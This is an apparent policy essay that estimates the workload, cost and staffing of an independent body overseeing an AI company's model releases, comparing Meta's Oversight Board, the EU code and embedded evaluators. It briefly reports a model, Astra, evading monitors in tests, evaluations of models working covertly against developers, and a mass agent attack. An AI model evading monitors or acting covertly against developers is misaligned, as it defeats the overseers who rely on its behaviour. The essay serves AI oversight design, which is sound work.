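| Work | Times a year | Hours per member each time | Staff hours each time | Hours per member in a year | Staff hours in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases | 6 | 30 | 200 | 180 | 1,200 |
| Internal deployments | 6 | 15 | 100 | 90 | 600 |
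| Serious incidents | 6 | 10 | 100 | 60 | 600 |
| Regular work | – | – | – | 100 | 800 |
| Total | | | | 430 | 3,200 |

Surveys by the National Association of Corporate Directors, an American membership organization, have found that directors of listed companies typically spend roughly 250 hours a year on each board. A member of the body judging deployments would need about 1.7 times as long, even if staff did most of the reading.

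If releases and internal deployments double while incidents and regular work stay the same, the totals change as follows. A full-time employee is assumed to work 1,600 hours a year after holidays, training and illness.

| | 6 releases a year | 12 releases a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per member, with staff | 430 | 700 |
| Staff hours | 3,200 | 5,000 |
| Full-time staff needed | 2 | About 3 |
| Hours per member, with no staff | 1,070 | 1,700 |

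If the body had no staff and reviewed 12 releases a year, each of the five members would have a full-time job, assuming they could all do the technical reading. If the two machine learning researchers on OpenAI's committee did all the staff work for six releases, each would need about 2,030 hours a year.

The amount of evidence affects staff hours almost as much as the number of releases does. If each release came with 6,000 pages instead of 3,000, and internal deployments grew in proportion, staff would need another 1,350 hours.

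### Deadlines and emergencies

The worst problem is that the work arrives in bursts, which annual totals don't show. OpenAI's Astra went from first warning to launch in 27 days, or about 19 working days. One employee can do roughly 130 hours of work in that time. A release and an ordinary incident would together need 300 staff hours, so the body would need three people to handle both in that time.

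The Hugging Face incident was highly unusual. Not For Private Gain reports that about 1,200 AI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that the attack itself involved over 17,000 separate actions. Someone who spent 30 seconds on each message or file would need almost 600 hours to review them all. A small body could not keep four or five people on standby for an emergency like that, so it would need an agreement that let it call in outside help within days.

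The estimate also covers only reading and asking questions. Running new tests takes much more work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a project in which six people from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, will spend four months inside OpenAI. They will examine four claims, including that training did not encourage models to work covertly against their developers and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. The project will take as much staff time as two people working for a year, which equals the whole estimate for six releases.

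### What it would cost

A reasonable guess is that a good AI researcher costs $600,000 a year, including pay, equipment and office space. Four staff would cost $2.4 million. Two outside assessments as large as Apollo's would cost another $2.4 million at the same rate. Paying five members $500 an hour for 430 hours each would add about $1.1 million, bringing the total to roughly $6 million a year.

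The OpenAI Foundation announced in March that it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year, mostly on grants. A properly staffed committee would cost about 0.6% of that. Even if it cost three times as much, the Foundation could still afford it.

Building an evaluation organisation costs much more. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026 for work that includes risk assessments and incident investigations. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, or at least $400 million a year combined. A guardian body can hire organisations like these for particular jobs instead of trying to match them.

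With this much money in the field, finding qualified people is probably harder than paying them. A safety specialist who could work at an AI company would have to accept a job without shares and perhaps a temporary ban on joining the company afterwards.

In this example each member would earn $215,000 a year, enough to make some people reluctant to lose the seat. Whoever sets that pay should therefore not be able to cut it after an unwelcome decision.

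### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known case of a technology company paying for outside overseers through a separate fund. It reviews Meta's decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram. The company put $130 million into an irrevocable trust in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. The trust pays the board's members and a separate staff who research the cases.

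Peters pointed out in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board* that Meta has to follow the Oversight Board's rulings on content, and that none of the Oversight Board's members sit on Meta's board of directors. OpenAI's committee is not separate from the company's board in this way.

Early press reports put Oversight Board members' work at about 15 hours a week. Over 48 weeks that is 720 hours, close to the estimate above for a body that reviews 12 releases a year. The Board controls its workload by choosing its cases. In 2023, users sent it almost 400,000 appeals and it issued about 50 decisions. A guardian body can't skip a major model because it is busy, but it can choose which tests to examine closely.

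A trust makes it harder for managers to punish a body for one decision by cutting its budget, but its money will eventually run out unless someone adds more. The Oversight Board announced job cuts in 2024. The board can order Meta to restore a post, but it can't delay an AI model. Meta can also make large changes to its content rules without the board, as it did in January 2025 when it loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised the company for acting hastily. An AI company that copied the trust would still have to give its guardian body the right to stop releases.

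### What the European code asks for

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer to requiring resources. Developers can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of the safety and security framework it keeps under the code.

Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to make someone, such as a board committee or another suitable independent body, responsible for overseeing their most serious risks. They also agree to give those responsible appropriate resources, including staff, money, information and computing power.

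The code doesn't specify how many staff are appropriate or require the overseers to have no financial stake, so a company could comply by relying on directors who own its shares. Still, a committee with no staff could reasonably ask its company how having none fits the code. The list usefully includes computing power, which a body needs if it wants to repeat a test.

### Who should employ the staff?

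A guardian body can borrow employees from the company, hire its own or pay outside evaluators. All three groups risk capture, which means gradually coming to see things as the people they oversee do.

| Arrangement | Cost to the body | Access to evidence | Main source of capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company lends staff | Little or nothing | Very good, because they know the systems | Managers decide their future pay and promotion |
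| The body hires staff | Perhaps $600,000 a year per specialist | As good as the body's rights to records | Years of working with the same managers |
| The body contracts evaluators | High, but only while they are needed | Whatever the contract allows | Hope of more work or future access |

Employees borrowed from the company can find the right file quickly and explain it, but they may have helped to write the report they are supposed to question. The company can also withdraw them. *OpenAI Report Card*, a highly critical assessment by campaigners, counts four safety-focused teams that OpenAI dissolved over roughly two years. A committee that depended on one of those teams would have lost its help.

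The body's own staff are safer in this respect, but they may grow attached to the company, as the Danish foundations' own chief executives perhaps did. Fixed terms of three or four years would limit this, but people would leave just as they had learned how the company works. The body could also bar staff from working for the company for a time after they leave. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* already includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods for outside evaluators, which the body could adapt for its own staff.

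How much those evaluators can see and publish depends on their contracts with OpenAI. In November 2026, OpenAI announced projects with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff would spend six weeks examining how OpenAI tests models for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

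The safety committee, however, will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes over access directly to the committee. The committee will get better information without paying for it. But this also creates more work for five part-time people, who will have to read the findings and may have to settle disputes between OpenAI and its evaluators.

Critics say the access is too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak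 to more people and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

Evaluators can face a conflict of interest however a company arranges payment. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment. But the two organisations hope to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, on terms they haven't settled. An evaluator that wants better access next year has some reason to avoid antagonising the company this year, even if it works for free.

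A company could also try to buy its evaluator. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, which is a good sign about its motives. But Goodfire's assessments are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. A guardian body should probably not count these assessments as independent review.

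Two to four permanent staff and a standing contract with at least two evaluators would be sensible for most bodies. The staff would know what to ask, and the evaluators could run tests and handle emergencies. The company's employees would still explain their own work, but others would check it too.

### Can AI do the reading?

Some of the records are too large for people to read. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts after its cybersecurity incidents. Reading them at one minute each would take 5,000 people a year of work. A body that wants to search records on this scale will have to use AI.

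The savings on ordinary reports would be smaller. If AI tools halved the time staff spent reading about releases and internal deployments, that would save about 675 of the estimated 3,200 hours, or 21%. Staff would still have to question employees, check the answers and investigate incidents.

The company's own model is the worst choice for reviewing its own safety, although it would be the most convenient tool because it already runs on secure systems inside the company. A committee could hardly rely on a model like Astra, which sometimes evaded monitors in tests, to point out the worst parts of its own file. Even a well-behaved model might miss a flaw for the same reason the company's tests missed it. If managers could read the committee's requests to the model, they would also learn what worried its members.

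A competitor's model would avoid some of these problems, but the company would understandably object to its secrets going to a rival. The body could instead run an open-weight model on its own computers. These models are some months behind the best ones. That lag matters less for finding a missing test in a long report than for judging whether a new kind of cyberattack would work.

Whichever model the staff choose, they can measure how much it misses by planting, say, 20 known problems in a set of files and counting how many it reports. If it found 18, its true success rate could still plausibly be as low as 70%, so they would need to repeat the exercise. Planted problems also resemble the ones people have already thought of. To have a chance of finding other kinds, staff would themselves need to read a random sample of the files, including some the model had marked as harmless.
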